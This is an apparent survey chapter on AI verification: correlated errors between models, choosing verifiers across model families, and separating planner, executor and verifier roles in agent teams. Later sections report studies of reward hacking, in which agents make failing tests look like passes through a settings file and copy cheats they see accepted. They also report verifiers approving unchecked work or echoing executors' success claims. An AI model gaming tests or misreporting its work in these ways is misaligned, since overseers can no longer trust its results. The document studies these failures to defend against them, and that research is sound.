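Two vendors can sell models with nearly identical errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer on multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

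A fresh context removes the conversation in which the generator produced its answer, but doesn't change the model's knowledge or habits. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed that a model review its own work in a new session, where it sees only the finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), by the same author, Song (not the Song of *Mind the Gap*), returned to the idea in a larger experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items, made up of code, tutorials and talks, and planted five errors in each. After Song excluded one run of doubtful origin, the same model's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, which was not a significant difference.

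The fresh context also made little difference to which errors the model found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 52% between two fresh sessions and 60% between a fresh session and the original one. With reviewers from other developers, it was 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anchan and Sen hypothesize that a fresh context does lower *ρ*, but they have not tested this.

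A new prompt can change a model's answers without making them much better, and the resulting disagreement isn't useful if the model can't do the task. Bui and Mai used three reviewing prompts to have a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters check its own calculations from small tables. The original answer and the three reviews all agreed on only 92 of 256 tables. But on 512 further tables, the original answer was right 30% of the time and the best reviewer 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

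### Checking within and across families

Lu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of self-, same-family and cross-family verification. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and generally largest when it checked another family's. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

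The group also tested whether verifiers are more likely to accept solutions that resemble their own. They used a small language model to turn the solutions of twelve models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problem were. In both the 24 same-family pairs and the 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were similar to their own. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs, but the gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a clear trend.

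But the averages also differ in which generators they include. When a strong model checks itself, its gain depends on one strong generator that makes few errors. When it checks other families, many of the generators are weaker, so there are more errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found that these errors are easier to spot. Some of the cross-family advantage would therefore appear even if family made no difference. Generator strength also complicates comparisons based on similarity, since two strong models may write similar solutions and also make subtler mistakes. A cleaner test would compare a generator's verdicts on its own answers with an equally accurate verifier's verdicts on the same answers, using a verifier from another family.

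Lu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in the Qwen3 family. The post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. However, they became substantially better at verifying answers from other model families, with the Qwen3 models improving the most.

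### Why reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little because they already check their work while solving the problem. Most of the models' solutions contain phrases such as "let me check", which seem to show this.

This could explain both the higher false-accept rates and the smaller gains. Suppose a model gets 40 answers out of 100 wrong. It can recognize the fault in 30 of these but not in the other 10, and one round of checking catches 80% of the faults it can recognize. If the model doesn't check its work while solving, a separate round of self-verification catches 24 of the 40 errors and accepts the other 16, so the false-accept rate is 40%.

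If the model instead makes that check while solving and repairs the 24 errors it finds, 16 remain, six of which it can recognize. An equally good second check catches 80% of those six, or about five, so the false-accept rate is 70%. The model checks as well as before, but it can't recognize most of the remaining errors. A verifier that misses different kinds of errors could still catch them.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Lu and colleagues counted a solution as self-checking if it contained any entry from a list of words and phrases that includes "wait" and "mistake". A match shows that the model wrote something that sounds like a check, but not that it found or repaired an error. The four families also differ in many other ways, including their size and training data. A direct test would be to stop a Qwen3 model from checking itself while solving and measure whether separate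 self-verification becomes more useful.

### Preference for a model's own text

A judge might also rate its own answers highly because of how they are written. Gorbett and colleagues credit this finding, called self-preference, to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). Other researchers have since looked for the same bias toward models of the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found self-preference in all of them, though it was relatively weak in GPT-4o. In nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the related model.

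Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers above a weak model's may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work showing that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. Error also arises when a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, because some of its near-random choices will favor its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimated this effect from judgments in which none of the answers was the judge's own. In reproductions of four well-known studies, a judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

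Some recent tests find that judges have little or no bias toward their own model or its family. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used three leading models as judges, tested the same models, and found no strong sign that judges were more lenient toward their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges showed no detectable extra preference for their own model's text.

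For a verifier that decides whether an answer is correct, self-preference is probably a smaller problem than shared errors. Removing every trace of the generator's style from an answer would not stop the verifier from accepting a wrong date if both models had learned the same wrong date.

### Shared errors across vendors

Models from different vendors share somewhat fewer errors than models from the same vendor, but they still share many. Kim and colleagues analyzed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Stanford's HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions had more options, two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

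Shared errors matter for verification because many verifiers solve the problem themselves and accept an answer that matches their own. Kim and colleagues simulated such a verifier by treating one model's answers as the answer key. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own vendor, because it counted the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

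More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a vendor raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, by contrast, sharing a vendor added nearly 7 points and the same increase in accuracy added less than 2. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for part of the link with accuracy, since two excellent models would both be marked wrong for giving the true answer.

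*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that judges favor models that resemble them. If this trend continues, using another vendor's best model as the verifier will provide less independence over time. A panel of judges has the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

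Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to test the usual advice to choose a verifier from a different family than the generator. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

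The change is so small because much of the overlap comes from the formula's *ab* term, which depends on the models' accuracy, not their similarity. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the models' families are a poor guide to the figure for any particular pair. These results come from probes and fixed claims, with the models' written reasoning switched off. The group notes that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written, so a change of family might matter more there.

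### A different verifier that made results worse

The clearest evidence against choosing a verifier only because it differs from the generator comes from *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026), in which swapping two models' roles turned a large gain into a loss. Shu had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 190 hard mathematics problems seven times and took a majority vote, then replaced one of the seven votes with one from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the verifier. This replacement can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three.

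Shu repeated the experiment with the models' roles reversed.

| | GPT-4o-mini on the panel, DeepSeek verifies | DeepSeek on the panel, GPT-4o-mini verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single panel answers | 64.1% | 84.1% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 86.1% | 63.2% |
| Four-to-three splits | 59 of 570 | 51 of 380 |
| Verifier right when the majority is wrong | 94% | 46% |
| Verifier right when the majority is right | 77% | 58% |
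| Correlation of verifier's errors with panel's | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Change in accuracy on the splits | +24.2 points | −11.2 points |

The two models' errors were almost uncorrelated in both arrangements, but only the stronger model helped as a verifier. Adding another GPT-4o-mini answer to its own panel had no effect on average.

The gain on the split cases follows from simple counting:

gain = 4/7 × (*w* × *h* − *r* × *m*)

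Here *w* is the share of splits in which the majority is wrong, and *h* is how often the verifier is right in those cases. The share in which the majority is right is *r*, and *m* is how often the verifier is wrong in those cases. The factor of 4/7 is the chance that the replaced vote belonged to the majority. DeepSeek's majority was right in 38 of the 51 splits, so GPT-4o-mini had only 13 wrong decisions to correct. In the other 38, where its errors could overturn a correct decision, it was wrong 42% of the time.

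Shu marked every answer right or wrong against the known solution and counted the marks as votes, which no working system could do. Shu also reanalyzed the data under ordinary voting, where the most common answer wins, looking at all the cases that one answer could change. The strong verifier still gained 15 points, but the weak verifier's loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. A weak model's wrong answer usually matches no other answer, so it rarely wins the vote. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a different but weaker model may not help, but less convincing evidence that it does harm in practice.

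Two of Shu's other tests show how much independent errors matter when the verifier is about as accurate as the panel it checks. In the first, Shu changed randomly chosen correct answers from a strong verifier to wrong ones until its accuracy matched the panel's. Using this verifier still raised accuracy on the split cases by 11.5 points. In the second, a coding test, GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall as the panel of Kimi-K2.7-Code answers it checked, but its errors fell on the same tasks as the panel's. It was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on the splits, where using it lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the test had only 14 splits, from nine tasks.

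### Checks that leave less to the verifier

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write short programs to operate software tools, found that the choice of verifier made no detectable difference. Before running a program, the system uses the task and the tools' documentation to list specific requirements, such as which tool to call and what type of value to return. The verifier checks the program against each requirement, and the generator fixes any failures.

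With GPT-4.1 in both roles, the system completed 85.2% of the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier instead, it completed 86.1%. This is one pairing with three trials, and the difference is well within the variation between trials. The result doesn't rule out a benefit of a few points, though there was little room for improvement because the method reached 84% to 88% with every model that LeVine and colleagues tested.

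The form of the check mattered far more. GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks in a single attempt, 60% when it criticized and revised its own program freely, and 85% when it worked from the list of requirements. A specific question about the documentation probably makes the check less likely to repeat the assumptions that misled the generator. But the documentation then becomes a source of shared error, and the method's advantage reversed when LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names in it.

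*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can catch its own errors without a change to its weights. Several attempts at the same task may produce different answers, which gives the verifier a specific question to check. The verifier can also spend all its effort on one claim, look up a source the generator never opened, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. Each gives the verifier something the generator lacked, as using a different model would.

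### When to prefer a different model to a better one

A builder can use the figures from Gorbett and colleagues to estimate roughly how much skill to give up for a verifier from another family. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and have an error correlation of 0.36, so they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. The table shows the effect of replacing one of them.

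| Replacement | False claims it accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other family, equal skill | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Other family, weaker | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family, better | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The model from the other family loses its advantage once it accepts more than about 26% of false claims. This figure is based on averages from probes, so the exact break-even point will differ between pairs, but the calculation suggests that coming from a different family can make up for only a small lack of skill.

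The type of task also matters. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested how well the probability that a second model assigns to a generator's answer separates right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the size of the second model's lead in accuracy made no difference, and pairs with a gap of 6 percentage points did as well as pairs with a gap of 47. On TriviaQA's open-ended questions, a larger gap helped, probably because a model of similar ability often lacks the same facts, and one pair of nearly equal models did worse than chance. All the models were small, and the second model was never less accurate than the generator, so the MMLU result doesn't support choosing a weaker verifier.

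In Song's experiment, the reviewer's skill seemed to matter at least as much as its origin. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, at 32.3%, but its lead over Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%. The experiment is also a weak test of shared blind spots because Claude planted the errors and may detect them more easily than its unintended mistakes.

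Using different models helped more when Song combined two reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from combining different models.

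A verifier from another vendor can also reject correct work that the generator's own model would accept. Song's outside reviewers sometimes flagged real features or tools as nonexistent, apparently because these were missing from their training data. A builder who works with new software should check the true-accept rate as well as the false-accept rate before switching vendors.

A system should use the verifier that differs most from the generator when the candidates judge about equally well, when the generator already checks its own work thoroughly, or when there is room for a second review. It should use the most skilled verifier when one candidate is clearly better, or when catching an error takes knowledge that the generator lacks. If the verifier can run a test or look up a source, that evidence may matter more than the verifier's skill or its difference from the generator.

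A model's family and its solo problem-solving score are not enough to choose a verifier. Bui and Mai had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each review Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,000 MMLU questions. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly on its own. Before review, 786 of the answers were correct, compared with 762 after Haiku 4.5's review and 813 after GPT-5.4-mini's.

Shared errors don't explain why Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini at reviewing answers from a model in its own family, though the result seems to favor cross-family verification. Haiku 4.5 repaired slightly more mistakes, 98 compared with 93, but did worse overall because it spoiled 122 correct answers, whereas GPT-5.4-mini spoiled 66. Across four generators, Bui and Mai compared choosing a reviewer by its solo score with choosing by the final answers on a set of test questions, where keeping the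 original answers was also an option. On new questions, choosing by final answers was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for choosing by solo score.

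## Keeping the two roles separate

A developer can make model B the reviewer of the `median` function by writing "you are the reviewer, do not edit the code" in its prompt. But if B has the same tools as model A, it can still rewrite the function and approve its own version, which nobody else has checked. To prevent this, the developer can enforce the role by giving B a read-only copy of the code, which B can't change even if it ignores the prompt.

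Enforcing a role means deciding what each model may read, what it may edit and whether it may approve the result. In *TeamBench*, a planner, an executor (the generator) and a verifier each work in a separate container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools for that role:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads | No access | Reads |
| Short brief | Reads | Reads | No access |
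| Code and other work files | No access | Reads and edits | Reads |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Reads and writes | Reads |
| Running commands | No | Yes | No |
| Final verdict | No | No | Writes |

No single model can read the full requirements, change the code and approve the result. The executor has to learn the details from the planner's messages, and the verifier has to judge the code by reading it and the executor's logs.

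Other systems separate roles in similar ways. *MS-Eval* (2026) uses lists of allowed and forbidden tools to make some helper agents read-only and let others write. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) creates hidden tests and the reference solution in separate sessions, which have different views of the repository and, by default, use models from different families.

A developer should probably set these permissions instead of leaving them to an orchestrator model. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models as managers of other agents in 41 scenarios. The precision of their workspace permissions never reached 50%, which means that less than half of the access they granted was needed.

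Enforcing a limit in software can be much more reliable than showing models how much of it they have used. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested this with a *TeamBench* task that allows the whole team 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, typically using about three times as many runs. Teams that could see the running total still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the software around the models refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task didn't fall.

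### How often verifiers approved failing work

*TeamBench* has 851 task templates, which produce 931 task instances. Most come from bug reports in open-source software. Another 161 were written for the benchmark and have critical constraints that appear only in the full requirements. A script grades each result. A result passes only if every check succeeds, and its partial score is the share of checks that succeed.

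The largest set of verdicts comes from 2,025 runs with small models from three vendors: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each was the verifier in 675 runs. Only 1,083 runs ended with a verdict. In those runs, the verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader and rejected 6.6% of the submissions that passed.

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Submissions that pass | Accepted submissions that pass |
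|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 100% | 60% | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 81% | 77% | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 97% | 36% | 22% | 43% |
| All three | 1,083 | 93% | 49% | 28% | 43% |

Approval by GPT-5.4 Mini multiplied the odds that a submission was correct by 2.7. Approval by Gemini-3 Flash multiplied them by only 1.06, so it carried almost no information. Even with the best of the three verifiers, more than half of the approved submissions were wrong, largely because the executors rarely succeeded.

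The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that hadn't finished. If a missing verdict counts as a rejection, the false-accept rate drops from 49.4% to 22.3%. The lower rate is approximate because it assumes that all 942 submissions were failing ones. It applies to a system that holds back anything without an explicit approval, which is the safer default. If missing verdicts count as errors instead, the verifiers failed in two thirds of all runs.

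A faulty grader could also make a correct approval look wrong. The researchers checked the graders more closely on 57 tasks, where the false-accept rate was somewhat lower but still high, at 38.7%.

The result comes from small models that could not run the code, so it doesn't show that stronger models, or verifiers with tools, would also approve half of all failing work. People also approved incomplete work under the same rules. In all 11 sessions where three people filled the three roles, the team declared its work complete, but the submissions passed only 60% of the grader's checks on average.

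### Approving, echoing and rewriting

The researchers found three recurring failures in the 384 wrong approvals. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the executor's evidence, most often when the verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5. Others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without comparing it with the requirements, most often when the verifier was Gemini-3 Flash. Sometimes a verifier tried to edit the code instead of judging it.

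In the `median` example, B might approve the function without opening the file. It might repeat A's message that all tests pass, although no test contains a list of even length. Or it might rewrite the function, perhaps correctly, and leave the new version without an independent check.

These failures need different remedies. Requiring the verifier to cite a line of code or a test result for each requirement makes it harder for the verifier to approve work it hasn't checked. Hiding the executor's summary keeps the verifier from repeating the summary's claims. Permissions can stop the verifier from rewriting the work, but they don't prevent the other two failures.

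In one study, enforcing separate roles reduced verifiers' attempts to edit the executor's code but did not significantly change the pass rate. The study compared prompted and enforced roles on 25 tasks, using models from three families. With prompted roles, the models shared tools and message history, and verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times. With enforced roles, they tried 72 times. The pass rate was 42.7% with prompted roles and 40.5% with enforced ones, but 148 matched pairs of runs may have been too few to detect a difference of a few points.

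Enforcing the roles didn't reduce violations overall. The share of steps that broke a role rule stayed at about 6%, and the executor did the planner's job 416 times, up from 261. An executor that can't see the full requirements may have to fill the gaps with its own plan.

Enforcing the separation is still useful for a builder who needs to know that the model approving the code didn't write it. But the builder shouldn't expect it to improve the code or the verdicts.

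### When a verifier or a team helps

The researchers also removed roles to measure what each one contributed. They used Gemini-3 Flash in every role on 155 tasks. Removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points, while adding a planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points.

A verifier can lower a team's score, as happened in one task where the executor had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The verifier read a patch that would have improved the score and asked for an extra safeguard. The executor overcorrected and broke a test that had passed. The team scored 0.25, while the team without a verifier scored 0.33.

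The 5.5-point result is weak evidence against verifiers in general, because Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three verifiers in the other experiment. The TeamBench website also reports the same average, 0.592, with and without the verifier, apparently from a slightly smaller set of 147 tasks.

The results are more mixed in the benchmark's main comparison, which covers 13 models and 90 tasks. Seven models passed more tasks with a verifier on the team, five passed fewer, and one passed the same number. The table shows the pass rates of five of the 13 models.

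| Model in every role | Single agent | Single agent without full requirements | Team without verifier | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, passed four more tasks with a verifier than without one. The apparent gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are much larger but hard to believe. Both models, like GPT-5.4, did far better as single agents when they could not see the full requirements. Withholding information shouldn't triple a model's pass rate, so something else in the setup probably lowered some of these scores. Sonnet's 20-point advantage as a team over a single agent is also poor evidence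 for teamwork, because a single Sonnet agent without the full requirements did as well as the team.

Teams seemed to help most where a single agent struggled. The researchers sorted the 155 tasks into five groups by the single agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the group where the single agent did worst and 8.8 points higher on the next. It scored 7 to 10 points lower on the other three. The team's average advantage over all tasks was 0.5 points, which was not significant.

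Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. A score on one task depends partly on luck, so the tasks with the lowest scores include some where the agent was unlucky. Any second attempt, by a team or by the same agent, would tend to do better on those tasks and worse on the ones where the agent had been lucky. A cleaner test would sort the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and compare the team's scores with those from another set.

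There are also good reasons to expect a real effect. In one task, a program written in three languages wouldn't build because its parts were written for different file layouts, and only the full requirements specified the correct one. The single agent spent most of its effort on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The team scored 1 after the planner passed on the right layout and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. If the executor would have succeeded alone, planning and verification only add chances to lose information or break working code.

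### Twenty-seven teams from three models

With three models and three roles, there are 27 possible teams. The researchers ran each team on 25 tasks, three times with different versions of the files, for a total of 75 runs per team. The TeamBench website lists every result, including these:

| Planner | Executor | Verifier | Pass rate | Cost of 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | 26.7% | $20.52 |
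| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 22.7% | $39.58 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | 22.7% | $10.98 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | 18.7% | $2.09 |
| Google | Google | Anthropic | 10.7% | $8.11 |

The best mixed team passed more often than the all-Anthropic team at about half the cost, but the difference of 4 percentage points is only three runs out of 75. The ranking of the teams also changed greatly between the three repetitions, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 means an identical order. A builder who copied the winning team would therefore be relying heavily on luck.

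Averages over many teams are more reliable. The nine teams with OpenAI's model as verifier had an average pass rate of 19.3%, compared with 17.4% for Anthropic's and 15.8% for Google's. OpenAI's verifier also had the lowest false-accept rate, and Google's had the highest. Pass rates varied less among teams with OpenAI's verifier, from 16% to 23%, while Anthropic's verifier was in the best team and the two worst.

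The cost savings are clearer than the differences in accuracy. The all-Anthropic team cost about 19 times as much as the all-OpenAI team and passed three more runs. The cheaper team is attractive if failed runs are cheap to detect and repeat. But OpenAI's verifier approved 36% of failing submissions, so the builder would need another way to detect failures.

Mixing models doesn't help by itself. Jiang and colleagues tested teams in which a verifier checked the planner's output before the executor acted on it. On software tasks, teams that used one model for all three roles scored 68% to 73%. The only team that clearly beat the best planner-executor pair without a verifier had GPT-5.4 checking plans by GLM-5.1, a weaker planner. In the earlier planning tests, GPT-5.4 had scored 80.4% and GLM-5.1 69.9%.

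### Stronger verifiers and better tools

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave the verifier a more capable model and a way to produce its own evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services and wrote tests for them, then acted as verifier in a fresh context. As verifier, it first wrote tests from the specification alone, so that the code's assumptions couldn't influence them. After the software froze those tests, the verifier could read the code and add more tests.

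The verifier was not allowed to repair anything. Sion and April argue that a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder, with the same incentive to declare the work finished. When a test failed, the builder received the input, the wrong behavior and the requirement it broke, but not the test itself. Withholding the test makes it harder for the builder to write code that passes without meeting the requirement.

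All the programs turned out to be correct, so the researchers evaluated the tests on 46 faults planted in reference programs. They ran the process five times for each service.

| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% |
| Verifier, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| Verifier, with access to the code from the start | 93.7% |
| Verifier, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
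| GPT-5.5 as verifier, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The extra faults mostly involved behavior that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. For example, a service had to recognize a repeated payment by the same user even in a new login session. The builder's code did this, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken this behavior.

This result seems to favor a fresh context more than Song's experiment, where reviewing in a new session made no significant difference. But Song's reviewers looked for errors, while these verifiers wrote tests that a program could run. The full verification also used about 126,000 more tokens per service. The builder didn't get the same budget to write more tests, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than from separating the roles. The weaker result for GPT-5.5 doesn't settle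 whether using another vendor's model helps, since it compares only one pair of models.

The more thorough verifier's test results were a poor basis for blocking programs. Blocking every program that failed any of its tests would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs. Most of these blocks came from a fault in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without their inputs. The generator identified the problem and left its code unchanged. With the fault fixed, eight of the 15 correct programs would still have been blocked. System designers should therefore let the generator dispute a failed test, and examine the dispute before blocking a release.

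Automated checkers can also be far too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that check agents' work. In one batch of 222 checkers, between 68 and 75 rejected every sample, correct or not, and caused over 93% of the wrong rejections. A builder can catch these by running each new checker on a result known to be correct.

A simpler read-only verifier can still be worthwhile. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), models handled customer requests for an online shop, such as returns and changed orders. Afterwards, the same model read at most the last eight messages and decided whether to accept the outcome. It rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the correct ones, for less than one cent per request.

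That verifier acted only after the work was finished, when the agent had already issued the refund. Rejecting a wrong refund could stop the system from reporting it as a success, but didn't reverse it. For actions that are hard to undo, the orchestrator needs the verifier's approval beforehand.

More verifiers don't always help, even with strong models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead model delegated work to others in a shared workspace, and prompts set the roles. The task was to recreate a program from its behavior and documentation. Adding verifiers beyond four helped little, and when GPT-5.6 Sol led the team, using the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for verification left the score essentially unchanged. Luna was useful for exploring the original program before Sol wrote any code, probably because working out what the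 program did was the hardest part of the task.

### What the verifier should not see

Separating the roles also means deciding which opinions the verifier sees. *TeamBench* had three models judge 285 submissions, once with the grader's result and once without it. Agreement among the models was 0.74 when they saw the result and 0.07 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models that saw the result had mostly repeated it, so their agreement was weak evidence about the submissions.

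Keeping the roles separate matters most when the first check can be fooled. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied code that cheats its tests, for example by adding a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but most verifiers let more through when they could see that the code had been reported as passing. Even the verifiers that caught nearly every cheat rejected some genuine solutions.

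A verifier may need to see test results, but it should know how the tests produced them. In the cheating example, a bare "passed" is misleading, while the settings file shows why the tests passed. A builder can ask the verifier for a verdict on the code before revealing the test result, or rerun the tests in a clean environment that ignores files from the generator.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

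A verifier's decision can also affect what other generators do next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

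Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against later agents copying it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record showed as accepted, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. The record still gave them a working example, even when the reviewer had rejected it.

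Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed how many agents cheated. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. The record also shows agents a method, since the cheat passes a test that every honest solution fails. This would explain why a rejection doesn't remove the temptation.

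Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one labeled "accepted". A verifier that finds a cheat after the automatic tests have approved it may therefore be too late to stop other agents from using it.

Cheating could also carry over to new work. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

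In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so cheating doesn't always persist. Cheating was also unusually tempting in these experiments, because no honest program could pass every test.

Models differed greatly, and their ranking depended on how they were tested. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Hu and colleagues gave models ten programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat its tests. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17%, and GPT-5.5 almost never. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the test results, it then cheated in 25% of those cases.

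A builder can limit the damage by controlling what the generator reads and what the verifier can edit. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The orchestrator could also keep rejected code out of the shared record and pass on only a description of the unmet requirement. Agents can't copy code they never see, but Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading.

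## Orchestrators that learn which model writes and which checks

In most of the systems described so far, a developer decides once which model writes and which one checks. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, trains orchestrators that make this decision for each request, and has sold a product based on them since June 2026. The product grew out of two research systems from December 2025, TRINITY and the Conductor.

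### How TRINITY assigns models and roles

TRINITY's orchestrator is Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to which Xu and colleagues attached a small component called a head. Each turn has four steps:

1. Qwen3-0.6B reads the user's request and everything that other models have written about it so far.
2. The head takes the 1,024 numbers that represent this text inside the model and turns them into ten scores. Seven are for the available models, and three are for the roles of thinker, worker and verifier.
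3. The orchestrator uses the scores to pick one model and one role.
4. It sends the transcript to that model with a prompt for the role, and adds the reply to the transcript.

In TRINITY, a thinker plans or criticizes, a worker (the generator) works on the solution, and a verifier answers "accept" or "revise" and can add a diagnosis. The run ends when a verifier accepts or after five turns. If no verifier has accepted by then, the user still gets the latest result, so an answer hasn't necessarily passed a check.

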